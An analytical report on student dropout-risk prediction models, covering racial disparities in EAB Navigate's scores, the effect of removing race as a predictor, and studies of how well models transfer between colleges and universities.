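The models predict better than grades alone. At Milwaukee, EAB reports an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for a model that uses only GPA. At South Dakota State, the figures are 0.78 and 0.68. If Milwaukee's advisers used EAB's model to contact the riskiest quarter of students, they would reach 47% of the students who leave, compared with 35% if they used GPA. About a quarter of the students in the test left, so roughly half of those contacted using EAB's model would have stayed anyway. EAB also checked the model separately for transfer students and for students at different levels of credits and GPA, but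 its report includes no check by race, which was one of the predictors.

### How often Navigate flags Black and White students

The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) names four universities that released risk scores broken down by race: Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* reports that Black students received high-risk scores at two to four times the rate of White students. Nearly all the universities The Markup examined used race as a predictor.

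Full counts are available for a fifth university. University of Central Florida's *Florida Sunshine Law Request* (2024) covers 56,763 undergraduates enrolled that spring, of whom 53% had a "high" rating:

| Group | Students | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 3,280 | 52% |
| Black men | 2,080 | 69% |
| White women | 13,158 | 43% |
| White men | 11,619 | 59% |

Overall, 59% of Black students and 50% of White students had a high rating, a ratio of about 1.2. The gap between men and women was wider than the gap between Black and White students, and White men had a high rating more often than Black women. The document doesn't mention whether race is one of the predictors.

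Central Florida's lower ratio doesn't show that its model is fairer. Half of White students were rated high risk, so the ratio could not exceed two even if every Black student were too. The ratio tends to shrink as a college flags more students, so The Markup's figures depend partly on where each university set its thresholds. Central Florida flags so many students because its model predicts whether they will graduate on time in their current major, which is harder to do than return the next term. More than half of the students rated high risk had a GPA of 3.0 or above.

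### Whether a higher flag rate is an error

Black students may receive more high-risk scores because a larger share of them leave before graduating. WUWM, Milwaukee's public radio station, reports that colleges in the area have graduation gaps of up to 20 or 30 percentage points between White students and Black and Hispanic students. An accurate model would reflect a gap like that in its scores.

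Even if every score is right, a model can flag Black students three times as often when they leave only slightly more often, so comparing the two ratios is not enough to show that the model is biased. Suppose each student has either a 60% or a 20% chance of leaving, and the model scores every student correctly and flags those at 60%. If 10 of the 100 students in one group have the higher risk, and 30 of the 100 in another, the model flags the second group three times as often. Yet on average 24 students leave the first group and 32 leave the second, only a third more.

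Even though this model is perfectly calibrated, it is more than three times as likely to give an unnecessary warning to a student who stays enrolled in college if that student is in the second group. It flags 4 of the 76 students who stay enrolled in the first group (5%) and 12 of the 68 in the second (18%).

Checking whether Navigate's scores were wrong for Black students requires comparing the scores with those students' later outcomes, not just counting students by race and risk band. Researchers have made this comparison for other models, using data from Virginia's community colleges and a national sample.

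### Extra help or an easier major

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the adviser does next. According to Universities of Wisconsin (2023), the Oshkosh campus uses Navigate's predictions to give students at high risk of leaving more support. If a flag leads only to extra support, overestimating a student's risk takes some staff time and perhaps lowers the student's confidence, and missing a student who needed help is the worse mistake. Researchers have tested, at Georgia State and in an eleven-university trial, whether such support keeps students enrolled.

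Overestimating a student's risk does harm if the flag leads an adviser to suggest an easier major. Faculty members told Feathers that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students away from maths and science. Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, told The Markup that college advisers already discourage Black, Latinx and Indigenous students from certain majors, and that the scores now give them mathematical backing. Denisa Gándara, a researcher interviewed in IHEP's *How can colleges use predictive algorithms equitably?*, warns that steering students into majors where they are more likely to succeed may widen economic inequality after college.

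The evidence that risk scores steer students into different majors comes from these accounts and from the software's design. It does not include counts of students who changed major because of a score, so the harm is plausible but its size is unknown.

Another reason to distrust Major Explorer is that one of the predictors is the average outcome in the student's major. In a model of graduation, for example, if 90% of chemistry students graduate, every chemistry student gets a value of 90% for that predictor. If the tool works by rescoring a student under a different major, the predicted risk will fall whenever students in the new major do better on average. But those students may do better because they arrived better prepared or with more money, and changing major would not give another student those advantages. EAB's own reports warn that the predictors do not imply causal effects, and whether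 changing major would help a student is a causal question.

Central Florida's figures suggest how misleading the averages could be. In its finance degree, 24% of students have a high rating, compared with 96% of students listed as "Pre-Finance". The subject is the same, so the difference must come mostly from who the students are and how far along they are. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between mechanical engineering, where 58% have a high rating, and the psychology BS, where 22% do.

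### What EAB and the universities did

EAB replied that its clients choose the variables. Ed Venit, an EAB executive, told Feathers that offering race as an option was meant to highlight disparities and "prod schools to take action to break the pattern". A college needs to know students' race to notice a disparity, but it can break the scores down by race without using race to calculate them.

The universities hadn't made much of a choice about using race in the model either. Administrators at Texas A&M did not know race was a predictor. Representatives of Texas A&M, Massachusetts Amherst and Wisconsin–Milwaukee told The Markup they didn't know exactly how the model weighed it. EAB had listed race as a high-impact predictor in a report to Milwaukee the previous August, but the report gave no weights.

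After the investigation, Texas A&M announced that it would remove the risk scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models that left out race. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, one professor said the university seemed to have removed the scores for some users, while another professor could still see them. Houston made no changes. An EAB spokesman said that clients had different views on demographic data and that the company would review its use with them.

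EAB has since renamed the scores "Predicted Support Levels". According to Central Florida, a "high" level means the university would have to give the student a lot of support for them to graduate on time in their current major. The new name shifts responsibility from the student to the college, which could improve conversations with advisers. The underlying calculation is probably much the same, since EAB (2022) describes translating the model's scores into support levels for display.

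In its current guidance, EAB promises each client a new report on the model's accuracy and variables every time it refreshes the model. It also advises colleges to track how well a model performs for different demographic groups, though its 2020 reports to Milwaukee and South Dakota State did not break down performance by race. The guidance does not rule out race as a predictor. The University of Montana tells its staff that demographic information influences a student's support level but does not specify which information.

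### Whether removing race solves the problem

Iris Palmer of the think tank New America told The Markup that removing race from the models would not necessarily help, because an algorithm can infer race from combinations of other data, such as postcode, high school and family income.

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) compared two versions of dropout models at one of the largest public universities in the United States. One version could use gender, first-generation status, high financial need and underrepresented minority status (defined as anyone not Asian or White), while the other could use none of these. They trained the models on earlier students and tested them on those who entered in fall 2018, 14,275 on campus and 6,939 online.

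Removing all four made almost no difference. Both versions of the model identified 54.1% of the on-campus students who left, and the share for online students fell from 67.3% to 67.1%. The gaps in accuracy between groups did not change significantly either.

Yu and colleagues did find a slight change. With the four attributes included, minority students on campus moved down the risk list by an average of 23 places out of 14,275, while other students moved up by 13. Removing the attributes would therefore make minority students look very slightly riskier, the opposite of what Texas A&M presumably hoped for.

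Palmer's explanation, that other data reveal race, doesn't fit this university well. The researchers tried to predict each of the four attributes from the remaining predictors, and only gender was predictable to much extent. But their data did not include postcodes or the names of high schools. A simpler explanation is that including race could add little to the model's accuracy, because 16.8% of minority students on campus left, compared with 13.7% of other students on campus. Race might add more at a university where the gap was 20 or 30 percentage points.

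The study's models also used first-term grades, so they don't cover students who have no college grades yet, the only group at Milwaukee for whom race was a high-impact predictor. Sanchez (2025) comes closer, in a study for the testing company ACT that predicts first-year GPA. Sanchez concludes that leaving out race introduces no notable bias and may even make predictions fairer. But first-year grades are a different outcome from dropping out, and ACT has an interest in the study's other recommendation, that colleges use ACT scores.

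These results suggest a college should gain little from keeping race in its model, since dropping it barely reduces accuracy. But there is little reason to expect that dropping it will close the racial gap in flags. Education Next (2021) notes that the strongest predictors of completion, such as GPA and credits earned, are correlated with group membership because of long-standing inequities. Texas A&M also took the scores off advisers' screens. That probably did more than dropping race, because advisers can't use a score they never see to steer a student, though it also meant losing whatever help the scores had brought.

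### Why local training was not enough

Distribution shift between colleges caused none of these problems, but a model trained on a college's own data still reflects the effects of whatever that college did badly. Suppose a university gave little help to Black students who entered in 2008, and many of them left. A model trained on those years will rate similar students as high risk, without distinguishing whether the students or the university caused the departures. The scores will be out of date if the university has since improved. Otherwise they will be accurate, but an adviser may still attribute the risk to the student rather than the university.

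The people using the scores were also poorly placed to question them. In *UMass EAB data request*, Feathers (2020) asked the University of Massachusetts Amherst for EAB's reports on its model. The university replied that it did not have the reports because EAB provided them, and it forwarded EAB's request to withhold them as trade secrets. EAB said it had given the university this information under a promise of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the university not having it. *EAB risk score reports (University Of Houston)* (Feathers, 2020) shows that the University of Houston could not release its records until the Texas Attorney General had ruled on them, because they contained a third party's information.

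Universities this large tend to have sizeable research offices, and any of them could have compared the scores with later outcomes by race in a few days if someone had known to ask. A college with two analysts has less time for this work and is more likely to rely on the vendor's report. In Milwaukee's case, the vendor assured the university in its report that advisers could use the model "with confidence".

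## Sharing models between institutions: Marist College's partners and a four-university test

EAB trains its models locally, and few researchers have measured how much accuracy a college loses by using a model trained elsewhere. An early study tested Marist College's model at four institutions with much poorer students.

### Marist's model at four other institutions

*Early Alert of Academically At-Risk Students* (Jayaprakash, Moody and colleagues, 2014) describes the model and what happened at Marist's partner institutions. The project began with a $250,000 grant, according to Campus Technology's *Marist College Deploys Analytics for Retention* (2014). The funders wanted evidence from disadvantaged students, but Marist had few. Only 16% of its students received Pell grants, which are federal aid for students in financial need.

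The model estimates the chance that a student will finish a course with less than a C. The researchers trained it on 9,938 course enrolments from fall 2010 and spring 2011 and tested it on 5,212 from fall 2011. The candidate predictors included age, sex, test scores, GPA, full-time or part-time status and activity in Sakai, Marist's learning management system. They also included a running score calculated from the marks an instructor had entered so far in Sakai's gradebook. Logistic regression did best of the four kinds of model the researchers tried.

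GPA and the gradebook score mattered most. A GPA one point lower multiplied a student's odds of a poor grade by about ten, and a gradebook score ten points lower roughly doubled them. Part-time students had 2.4 times the odds of full-time students with the same grades.

Only about 7% of the course grades at Marist were below C. To keep the model from classifying nearly every student as safe, the researchers resampled the training records until about half were at-risk cases. On the fall 2011 test, the model flagged just over 84% of the students who went on to get less than a C (its recall). It wrongly flagged just under 13% of the students in good standing, and about a third of its flags were correct.

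Resampling also inflates the scores. Raising the share of at-risk cases from 7% to 50% multiplies the odds of being at risk by about 13. A score of 90%, where the "high risk" band began, would correspond to a true chance of roughly 40% at Marist. The scores could still rank students usefully, but an instructor who read them as percentages would have greatly overestimated students' risk.

The four partners were Cerritos College and College of the Redwoods, both community colleges in California, and two historically Black universities, Savannah State and North Carolina A&T. Pell grants went to 45% of students at Cerritos, 44% at Redwoods, 78% at Savannah State and 61% at North Carolina A&T. All four had much lower retention than Marist. The Pell figures reflect students' finances rather than the institutions' budgets, but the trial required little work from the partners' analysts. Three times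 a semester, each partner supplied anonymised records, and Marist ran the model and returned a list of flagged students for the instructors. Most of the courses were introductory. North Carolina A&T took part only in fall 2012, and the others in both spring and fall.

At Cerritos, Redwoods and Savannah State, recall averaged 74.5% and ranged from 61% to 84.5% across individual reports. Gardner and colleagues later cited roughly this range for all four partners, but it leaves out North Carolina A&T, where recall was only 45% to 56% and the model missed about half of the students who needed help.

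Jayaprakash and colleagues don't explain that result. Poverty alone can't account for it, since Savannah State has more Pell recipients and did much better. Missing data is one possible cause. When a student had no gradebook score, the software filled in the average from Marist's training records, so a failing student whose instructor kept marks on paper could look average. The researchers warn that the model may work poorly at institutions where partial grades or GPAs are unavailable.

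The same two predictors probably explain why the model held up as well as it did elsewhere. The gradebook score is made up of marks that count towards the final grade, so three-quarters of the way through a semester the model is partly adding up a grade that is nearly settled, and a failed midterm lowers that grade at any college. Retention is harder for a borrowed model to predict, because a student's record contains no similar partial result.

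On average, the model wrongly flagged 26% of the partners' students in good standing, twice the rate at Marist, and the highest figure was 43%. Jayaprakash and colleagues suggest that a model tuned to a college with 7% of students at risk will raise more false alarms where far more students struggle. A larger share of struggling students can't fully explain the increase, because the false-alarm rate counts only students who end up in good standing. Those students must also have had records that looked worse by Marist's standards. For example, a student with a GPA of 2.3 who gets through a course with a C is probably more common at Cerritos than at Marist.

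### What happened when instructors contacted flagged students

The researchers also tested two ways of responding to a flag. They assigned 3,176 students to three groups by course section, and in most cases the same instructor taught one section in each group. In the first group, instructors emailed flagged students to express concern and suggest office hours or tutoring. In the second, the email invited students to an online support site with Khan Academy videos, free textbooks, student mentors and support staff. The third group got no message. Instructors decided which flagged students to contact, and the messages became more serious as the semester went on.

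| At-risk students, both semesters | Email | Email and support site | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students compared | 277 | 254 | 165 |
| Average final grade | 70.8 | 71.1 | 66.3 |
| Average among Pell recipients | 70.1 | 70.1 | 65.5 |

Students who got a message finished 4 to 5 points higher than those who didn't. The support site had no measurable benefit beyond that of the email, which costs almost nothing to send.

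But contacted students also withdrew from their courses more often (25.6% compared with 14.1%). The paper gives these same percentages for fall alone and for both semesters combined, and one pair must be wrong because the spring figures were lower (20.9% and 13%). The difference was statistically significant in fall but not in spring.

The higher grades may partly result from the withdrawals. Suppose 100 students are heading for an average of 66, and the 12 weakest, heading for 45, withdraw. The average of the other 88 is about 69, although nobody has learned more. If the researchers left students who withdrew out of the averages, this effect would account for well over half of the improvement.

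The way the researchers chose students to compare is also a problem. A student counted as treated after receiving a single message, but entered the comparison group only with an average risk of "medium" or higher across all three reports. A student who had one bad month and then recovered would therefore count in the treated group but not in the comparison group, which would make the messages look effective even if they had no effect. The rule may also distort the withdrawal figures, because a student who quit early would be missing from the later reports and might never have qualified for comparison. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the messages raised grades, and not much stronger evidence that they caused students to withdraw.

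Withdrawing can be sensible. At Marist, a student who withdrew in the first half of the semester got a W, while one who withdrew later got an F. The partners recorded the timing of withdrawals too inconsistently for the researchers to say how many students withdrew early enough to benefit. The model wrongly flagged a quarter of students in good standing, so some of those who withdrew may have been on course to pass. The only safeguard was that the instructor could decide not to send the email.

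### Four universities exchange models

Marist's partners had no locally trained models of their own, so nobody knows whether a recall of 74.5% was poor for Cerritos or about the best that any model could have managed. Gardner and colleagues closed this gap by training a model at each of four public universities and testing every model at every university. They refer to the universities by letter:

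| University | Training records | First-year retention | Underrepresented minority students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 80% | 40% |
| B | 1,000 | 57% | 24% |
| C | 20,000 | 94% | 36% |
| D | 30,000 | 98% | 14% |

All the students were in their first year of a bachelor's programme. University B most resembles the colleges that need outside help, because it has few past students whose records can train a model and loses 43% of each entering class.

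Privacy law made it difficult to pool the records, so each university kept its data and shared only the weights of its finished models. To make the weights usable on one another's data, the universities first had to agree on a common format and convert their records to it, which took a year. The format covers high-school grades, test scores, age, sex, ethnicity, major, first-term grades and the credits a student attempted and failed. Another 62 columns record how many credits the student took in each subject area. The researchers dropped variables that some universities lacked or defined too differently to reconcile. The final list includes no variables on financial aid or activity in a learning management system.

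The researchers trained the models on students who entered before fall 2019. They used half of the fall 2019 entrants to choose between models and the other half to test them. The results below are for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which performed better than the boosted trees and neural networks they also tried.

### Direct, voting and stacked transfer

University A's model estimates that a student with record *x* has probability *p*ₐ(*x*) of leaving, and the other universities' estimates are written the same way. Gardner and colleagues compare three ways a target institution can use such models.

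In direct transfer, the target institution uses one source institution's model unchanged. If B borrows A's model, a student's score at B is *p*ₐ(*x*).

Voting transfer averages the scores from all the other institutions' models. With *n* institutions, the score at target *t* is

score(*x*) = ( 1 / (*n* − 1) ) × Σ *p*ⱼ(*x*), summed over every institution *j* except *t*

Despite its name, this method averages the estimated chances instead of counting yes-or-no votes. It doesn't need data on the target college's past students, so a college without any historical records could use it.

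Stacked transfer does need local records. The target adds the borrowed scores to each past student's record as extra predictors, giving

*x*′ = ( *x*₁, …, *x*_d, *p*₁(*x*), …, *p*ₘ(*x*) )

where *d* is the number of ordinary predictors and *m* the number of models. It then fits a new model to these longer records and its own students' outcomes. The fitting decides how much weight each borrowed score gets.

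An invented example shows how voting works. Suppose B wants to know which of two students to call first:

| | A's model | C's model | D's model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 50% | 10% | 6% | 22% |
| Student 2 | 30% | 14% | 10% | 18% |

The models from C and D both give Student 2 the higher risk, but the average ranks Student 1 as higher risk. The formula weights the models equally, but A's model affects the ranking more because its scores are further apart. This is likely to happen whenever one university loses many more students than the others, since a model from a university where 98% of students stay will give nearly everyone a very low risk.

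### What borrowing did to AUC

The next table shows how far each method's AUC was above or below that of the target's locally trained model. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Target | A's model | B's model | C's model | D's model | Voting | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −0.019 | −0.015 | −0.057* | −0.022 | +0.010 |
| B | −0.022 | – | +0.004 | −0.041 | +0.025 | +0.026 |
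| C | −0.094* | −0.079* | – | −0.043 | −0.050 | +0.006 |
| D | −0.039 | +0.019 | +0.013 | – | +0.003 | 0.000 |

Gardner and colleagues cite earlier dropout models with AUCs between 0.7 and 0.9, and EAB's model for Milwaukee beat GPA alone by 0.10. C would lose 0.094 by borrowing A's model, which could eliminate most of the benefit of having a model.

Direct transfer gave inconsistent results. Nine of the twelve borrowed models ranked students less well than the local model, and three of these differences were significant. According to the paper's text, results were mixed at "A and D", but it also lists D among the universities where every borrowed model matched the local one. The paper's detailed results show that the two universities with mixed results were A and C.

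A college could not have used a simple rule about institutional similarity to choose which model to borrow. C and D have almost the same retention rate, but the weights in their models were less alike than those of any other pair. They scored 0.17 on a measure where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no relation, while A and B scored 0.46. Even so, C's model worked well at D. Overlapping predictors could explain this, because two models can rank students similarly when one relies on GPA and the other on failed credits.

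The difference between voting and the local model was not statistically significant at any of the four universities. At A, the models from B and C each did slightly better alone than voting did, and at C, D's model did. Voting protects against picking the worst model, which a college with no past data cannot identify.

Stacking produced no detectable improvement. University B was the most obvious candidate to benefit from other universities' data because it had only 1,000 records. Its AUC rose by 0.026, but the standard error was more than twice that, and voting produced almost the same gain without using B's records.

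### The gaps between groups

Gardner and colleagues also calculated AUC separately for four groups of students, defined by sex and underrepresented-minority status. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest of the four AUCs.

| Target | Local model | Directly borrowed models | Voting | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.140 | 0.109 to 0.143 | 0.122 | 0.157 |
| B | 0.311 | 0.241 to 0.356 | 0.255 | 0.308 |
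| C | 0.121 | 0.093 to 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.121 |
| D | 0.321 | 0.328 to 0.492 | 0.364 | 0.327 |

Voting gave a smaller gap than the local model at three universities and a larger one at D, but none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The study therefore provides no evidence that averaging borrowed models makes a college's predictions less fair. The researchers also found no systematic relationship between a model's AUC and the size of its gap after accounting for the university and the type of transfer.

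The gaps are large even for local models. A gap of 0.32 in AUC could mean 0.90 for one group and 0.58, not much better than guessing, for another. In 17 of the 24 combinations of target and method, the group with the lowest AUC was women who did not belong to an underrepresented minority. Measuring by sex or minority status alone gave considerably smaller gaps, so a college that checks only one trait at a time can miss a group for which its model predicts poorly.

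Some of the gap at B and D is probably noise. If B's 1,000 training records cover six entering classes, its test group had only about 80 students, of whom perhaps seven or eight were minority men. The largest difference between four such imprecise estimates will be well above zero even if the model ranks every group equally well. Gardner and colleagues report that 20 of the 24 gaps differ significantly from zero, but a model with no real difference between groups could easily produce a significant gap too.

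### How much the four universities can tell a small college

The claim that voting matches a local model rests on a failure to find a difference, and the study could have missed a fairly large one. These are the 95% confidence intervals implied by its standard errors:

| Target | Voting compared with local model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.022 | −0.053 to +0.009 |
| B | +0.025 | −0.097 to +0.147 |
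| C | −0.050 | −0.109 to +0.009 |
| D | +0.003 | −0.126 to +0.132 |

At three of the universities, the data are compatible with a loss of around 0.10. D's interval is wide despite its 30,000 training records because the precision of an AUC depends mostly on the number of students with the rarer outcome. By the same rough arithmetic as for B, D's test group would have had about 2,500 students, of whom only about 50 left. C's loss is close to statistically significant (*p* = 0.096), although the paper's text says that all the *p*-values were above 0.1.

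Showing that two methods are equally good requires setting the largest acceptable loss and ruling out anything bigger. If that limit were 0.05, voting would narrowly fail the test at A and clearly fail it at the other three universities. A rough average of the four results, with more weight on the more precise ones, puts the change in accuracy from voting at −0.024, with an interval from −0.051 to +0.002. Voting therefore probably reduces accuracy slightly. It is still useful to a college with no usable records, which would otherwise have no model or one chosen blindly.

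A bigger doubt is whether the results apply to colleges with fewer resources. Gardner and colleagues note that all four universities could prepare large datasets for research, a capacity many colleges lack. None was a community college, and none of the students were in two-year programmes. Researchers have since tested borrowed models at community colleges.

The study also leaves out calibration, which AUC doesn't measure. Suppose each university's model is calibrated at home and that students at all four have similar records. The average score at B would then be about 9%, the average of the departure rates at A, C and D, while 43% of B's students actually leave. At D, the average score would be 23%, while only 2% leave. If B's students had weaker records and D's had stronger ones, the scores would move somewhat closer to the actual rates, but averaging the models doesn't ensure that they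 match. A college that used voting to decide how many advisers to hire could end up with a number several times too high or too low.

*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) offers some direct evidence of this problem in single courses. It examines three theoretical computer science courses at two universities, with 137, 104 and 148 students. Both accuracy and calibration fell when a model moved between universities with different base rates. Random forests fitted the original course best, but a simpler regression with a penalty on its weights transferred better to other courses. This agrees with Gardner and colleagues' findings on simple models, though the courses are a small and rather specialised sample.

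One possible improvement is to adjust the source model to the target's students before using it. In *Evaluation of the Instance Weighting Strategy for Transfer Learning*, Luzan and Brooks (2024), the second of whom also worked on the four-university study, tested a method that gives more weight to source students who resemble the target's. For example, if part-time students make up 5% of the source and 40% of the target, each part-time student's record would count eight times as much. The method improved the model's fit overall and for every demographic group they considered. It also reduced disparities between groups in a simulation where the college could help only 10% of its students. Weighting can adjust for a different mix of students, but it can't correct a predictor that means something different at the target, because the model is still based on what part-time study meant at the source.

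### Sending the code to the records

A college can also get outside help by keeping its records in place and letting outsiders run their programs on them. Fields and colleagues used this approach, called remote data science, in their June 2026 study at Concordia University Wisconsin. The two outside researchers came from Marquette and Georgetown.

The project kept the real records, with 48 variables for each of the 720 students, on a server at Concordia that had no direct connection to the internet. Researchers developed their programs using made-up records on a second server, hosted on Microsoft's cloud service. When a program was ready, someone at Concordia read through it for malicious code and for outputs that might reveal a student's data. An administrator then copied the approved program to the Concordia server and ran it there, and the researcher got back summary results such as counts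 of right and wrong predictions.

The made-up records contained values of the right type and range, such as a GPA between 0 and 4 or an age between 18 and 25, with no statistical connection to the real students. Fields and colleagues chose this over more realistic synthetic data partly because realistic data can leak information about the people behind it. Realistic data also performed poorly in a test on a public dataset that imitates education records, where training on it cut recall from 0.87 to 0.43. Adding differential privacy, which means adding enough random noise that no single person's record noticeably affects the result, reduced performance further. The simpler records contain no patterns to learn, so a researcher can check that a program runs but cannot tell whether it predicts anything until Concordia returns the results.

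The three models scored almost the same on the study's main measure, macro F1, at 0.690 to 0.695. F1 combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are correct) and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and macro F1 averages the scores for leavers and stayers. For stayers, the models scored 0.85 to 0.87, but labelling every student a stayer would also score 0.85, because 528 of the 720 stayed. For leavers, the models scored only 0.52 to 0.54, which reflects how many leavers they missed. Fields and colleagues blame the imbalance between the two groups and expect resampling to help, as it had in their earlier work on a similar class.

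The privacy measures did not cause the weak predictions. Concordia ran the same programs on the real data that it would have run without the measures, so it got the same results. The measures did take extra time, which went to reviews and technical faults. For example, the added noise sometimes produced invalid numbers, and programs failed because the researchers' software versions differed from the server's.

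The review also found a privacy risk in the Georgetown researcher's analysis, which needed a separate output for each student. Someone might have used those outputs to work out whether a particular person was in the data, so Concordia added noise to them before release. OpenMined's *NAIRR Project on Privacy-Preserving Student Retention Research*, an account by the nonprofit that makes the software, treats this as evidence that privacy still depends on human judgement.

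Fields and colleagues studied only Concordia students, so their work provides no evidence on whether a model trained at one college works at another. They call it inter-institutional, but only the researchers came from different institutions. In the four-university study, the universities exchanged finished model weights once. Fields and colleagues class that study as federated learning, in which institutions train one model together by repeatedly exchanging updates, but Gardner and colleagues had ruled that method out as too demanding.

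For a small college, remote data science could replace the analyst who builds the model. It would not provide more student records to train the model on, though OpenMined says the next step is for several universities to contribute records to a shared analysis. The college would also need a secure server and someone able to spot a privacy leak in another person's code, which may take nearly as much skill as writing the model. Setting up the software took more than two months the first time, with a lot of help from its makers, but only two hours in a later exercise. For an office of two people, reviewing code is therefore more likely to be the lasting obstacle.

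## Twenty-three community colleges and models trained elsewhere

The four-university study left out community colleges. Yao, Cortez and Yu ran the most direct test of what happens when these colleges use a model trained elsewhere. They trained a model at each of 23 community colleges in one southeastern state and at four public research universities in three states, then measured how well each model predicted retention at community colleges whose students were not in its training data.

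### The colleges and the local yardstick

The records cover more than 800,000 first-time students who entered in the fall of 2013 through 2019. The models were trained on students who entered through 2018 and tested on those who entered in 2019. The universities only supplied models. Each of the 23 community colleges could borrow a model from any of 26 other institutions, which makes 598 pairings.

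As in the four-university study, no student records moved between institutions, and every model could use only variables that all the institutions could supply. Yao, Cortez and Yu acknowledge that this restriction may have excluded some useful predictors. They used a neural network because it worked with every remedy they wanted to try.

They compared each borrowed model with an "ideal local" model, trained on data from the target college's own past students. The loss from borrowing is the local model's AUC minus the borrowed model's.

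That is a demanding standard, because these colleges had a lot of data. Yao, Tang and colleagues later studied 23 community colleges in a southern state, probably the same ones, and counted 1,307,789 first-time students in 12 entering classes. That is an average of about 4,700 per college each year, or about 28,000 over six years of training data. A local model trained on as few students as Fields and colleagues had at Concordia would be much less reliable, so a college that small would probably lose less by borrowing a model and might even benefit.

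Yao, Cortez and Yu left out later cohorts to avoid the effects of COVID-19, but they only partly succeeded, because students who entered in fall 2019 counted as retained if they were enrolled in fall 2020, several months into the pandemic. This disruption affected the results of both the local and borrowed models, so the comparison between them is still reasonably fair, but their AUCs may not be typical of an ordinary year. The same is true of the four-university study, which also tested its models on fall 2019 entrants.

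### Direct transfer depends on the source

When a community college used another institution's model unchanged, the model's AUC varied substantially depending on which institution had trained it. The paper charts the results for every pairing, but its text doesn't say how large the variation was. The AUC gap between groups of students, defined by sex and underrepresented-minority status, also varied with the institution that had trained the model.

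This variation matters more to a buyer than the average loss does, because a college that buys one externally trained model gets only one of the 26 possible results. The college would want to know before signing whether that model predicts well for its own students, but it may have no way to test this.

### Forecasting the loss from public data

Yao, Cortez and Yu asked whether a college could predict the loss from public information. They took 64 variables on each institution from the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS), the federal government's database on colleges. The variables cover general characteristics of the school, academic composition, student demographics, completion rates, cost, and financial aid.

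Each pair of institutions received a similarity score for each group of variables, based on Gower's distance, which can handle both numerical and categorical variables. For a numerical variable, the distance is the difference between the two institutions divided by the range across all institutions. If enrolment ranges from 2,000 to 42,000, colleges with 5,000 and 15,000 students are 10,000 / 40,000 = 0.25 apart, a similarity of 0.75. For a categorical variable, such as whether a college is urban or rural, the similarity is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The score for a group is the average similarity across its variables.

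They then fitted a regression across the pairings:

AUC loss = β₀ + β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + … + β₆*X*₆ + error

where the *X*'s are the six similarity scores. Borrowed models lost less when the two institutions had similar general characteristics, academic composition, demographics and completion rates. Together, the six scores explained 60% of the variance in AUC loss. A second regression with the same scores explained only 5.6% of the variance in the AUC gap.

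Similarity explains 60% of the variance in AUC loss, but this reduces the typical forecast error by only about 37%, because the error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share, and the square root of 0.4 is about 0.63. If AUC losses typically differ from their average by 0.05, a forecast based on similarity would have a typical error of about 0.03, which is still useful to a college choosing between models. For the AUC gap, the same calculation gives an improvement of only 3%, so a forecast would be hardly better than assuming that every pairing has the average gap.

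The researchers also combined the categories into one overall score, giving category *i* the weight

*W*ᵢ = |βᵢ| / (1 + *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the *p*-value of its coefficient, and then scaling the weights to add up to 1. They left out cost, because similarity in cost went with larger losses. The formula is lenient towards weak evidence, since even a *p*-value of 1 only halves a category's weight.

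Problems became more pronounced when the overall score fell below 0.5. But the pairings formed two clusters, one with scores from 0.15 to 0.45 and the other from 0.65 to 0.95. Few pairings, if any, scored between those clusters, so the data can't show whether trouble begins at 0.5 or at 0.6.

The paper doesn't identify the two clusters. The lower one most likely consists of the 92 pairings between a university and a community college, and the upper one of the 506 pairings between two community colleges. Results varied relatively little within each cluster. If this reading is right, much of the score's predictive power comes from whether the model was trained at a community college or a research university, which a college could find out without any calculation.

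The researchers chose the score's weights using the same losses that the score was then supposed to predict, and the 598 pairings involve only 27 institutions. A college in another state that applied these weights should therefore expect less accurate forecasts.

A college can still use this result when buying a model. IPEDS data is free, and comparing two colleges on size, completion rates and student demographics takes an afternoon. But the college needs the vendor to name the institutions whose student data it used to train the model. A vendor that refuses is withholding the most useful information a college could have about the model's accuracy, short of a test on the college's own students.

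### Why unfairness is harder to foresee

A college can't use the same comparison to rule out a model that works much worse for some groups of its students. Similarity in general characteristics, academic composition and cost was associated with slightly smaller AUC gaps, while similarity in completion rates was associated with larger ones. None of these patterns explains enough of the variance to be a sound basis for choosing a model.

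The later study by Yao, Tang and colleagues suggests a reason. They measured concept shift, the change in how predictors relate to retention, separately for four groups defined by sex and minority status. The AUC gap tended to be larger where concept shift was much greater for some groups than for others (*p* = 0.002). The gap had no detectable relationship with differences between groups in covariate shift, the change in students' characteristics (*p* = 0.92).

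The kind of information in IPEDS didn't matter here. A college can learn from IPEDS that 30% of students at both institutions are Black or Hispanic, but not whether a C in first-term maths is an equally strong sign of leaving for Black women at both. The evidence is again indirect, because the later study compared years, not colleges.

The effects of these shifts are even harder to predict when traits are combined. In the study's simulations, shifts that affected two overlapping groups in the same direction could partly cancel out, while shifts in opposite directions could widen the AUC gap. In the real records, no group consistently had the worst predictions across the 23 colleges. A college therefore can't assume that a model will serve the same group badly on its campus as it did elsewhere.

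### Borrowing from the most similar institution

As a first remedy, Yao, Cortez and Yu gave each community college the model from the institution with the highest overall similarity score. At 21 of the 23 colleges, this model had a higher AUC than a model from a randomly chosen institution would be expected to have.

Picking at random is a weak baseline, though, because a random pick is sometimes a research university. Suppose the universities' models have an AUC of 0.62 at some community college, and the models from the other 22 community colleges all have 0.70. The expected AUC of a random pick is then 0.688, and any community college's model would have a higher AUC than that. A comparison with a randomly chosen community college's model would have shown whether using the similarity score is better than choosing any other community college's model.

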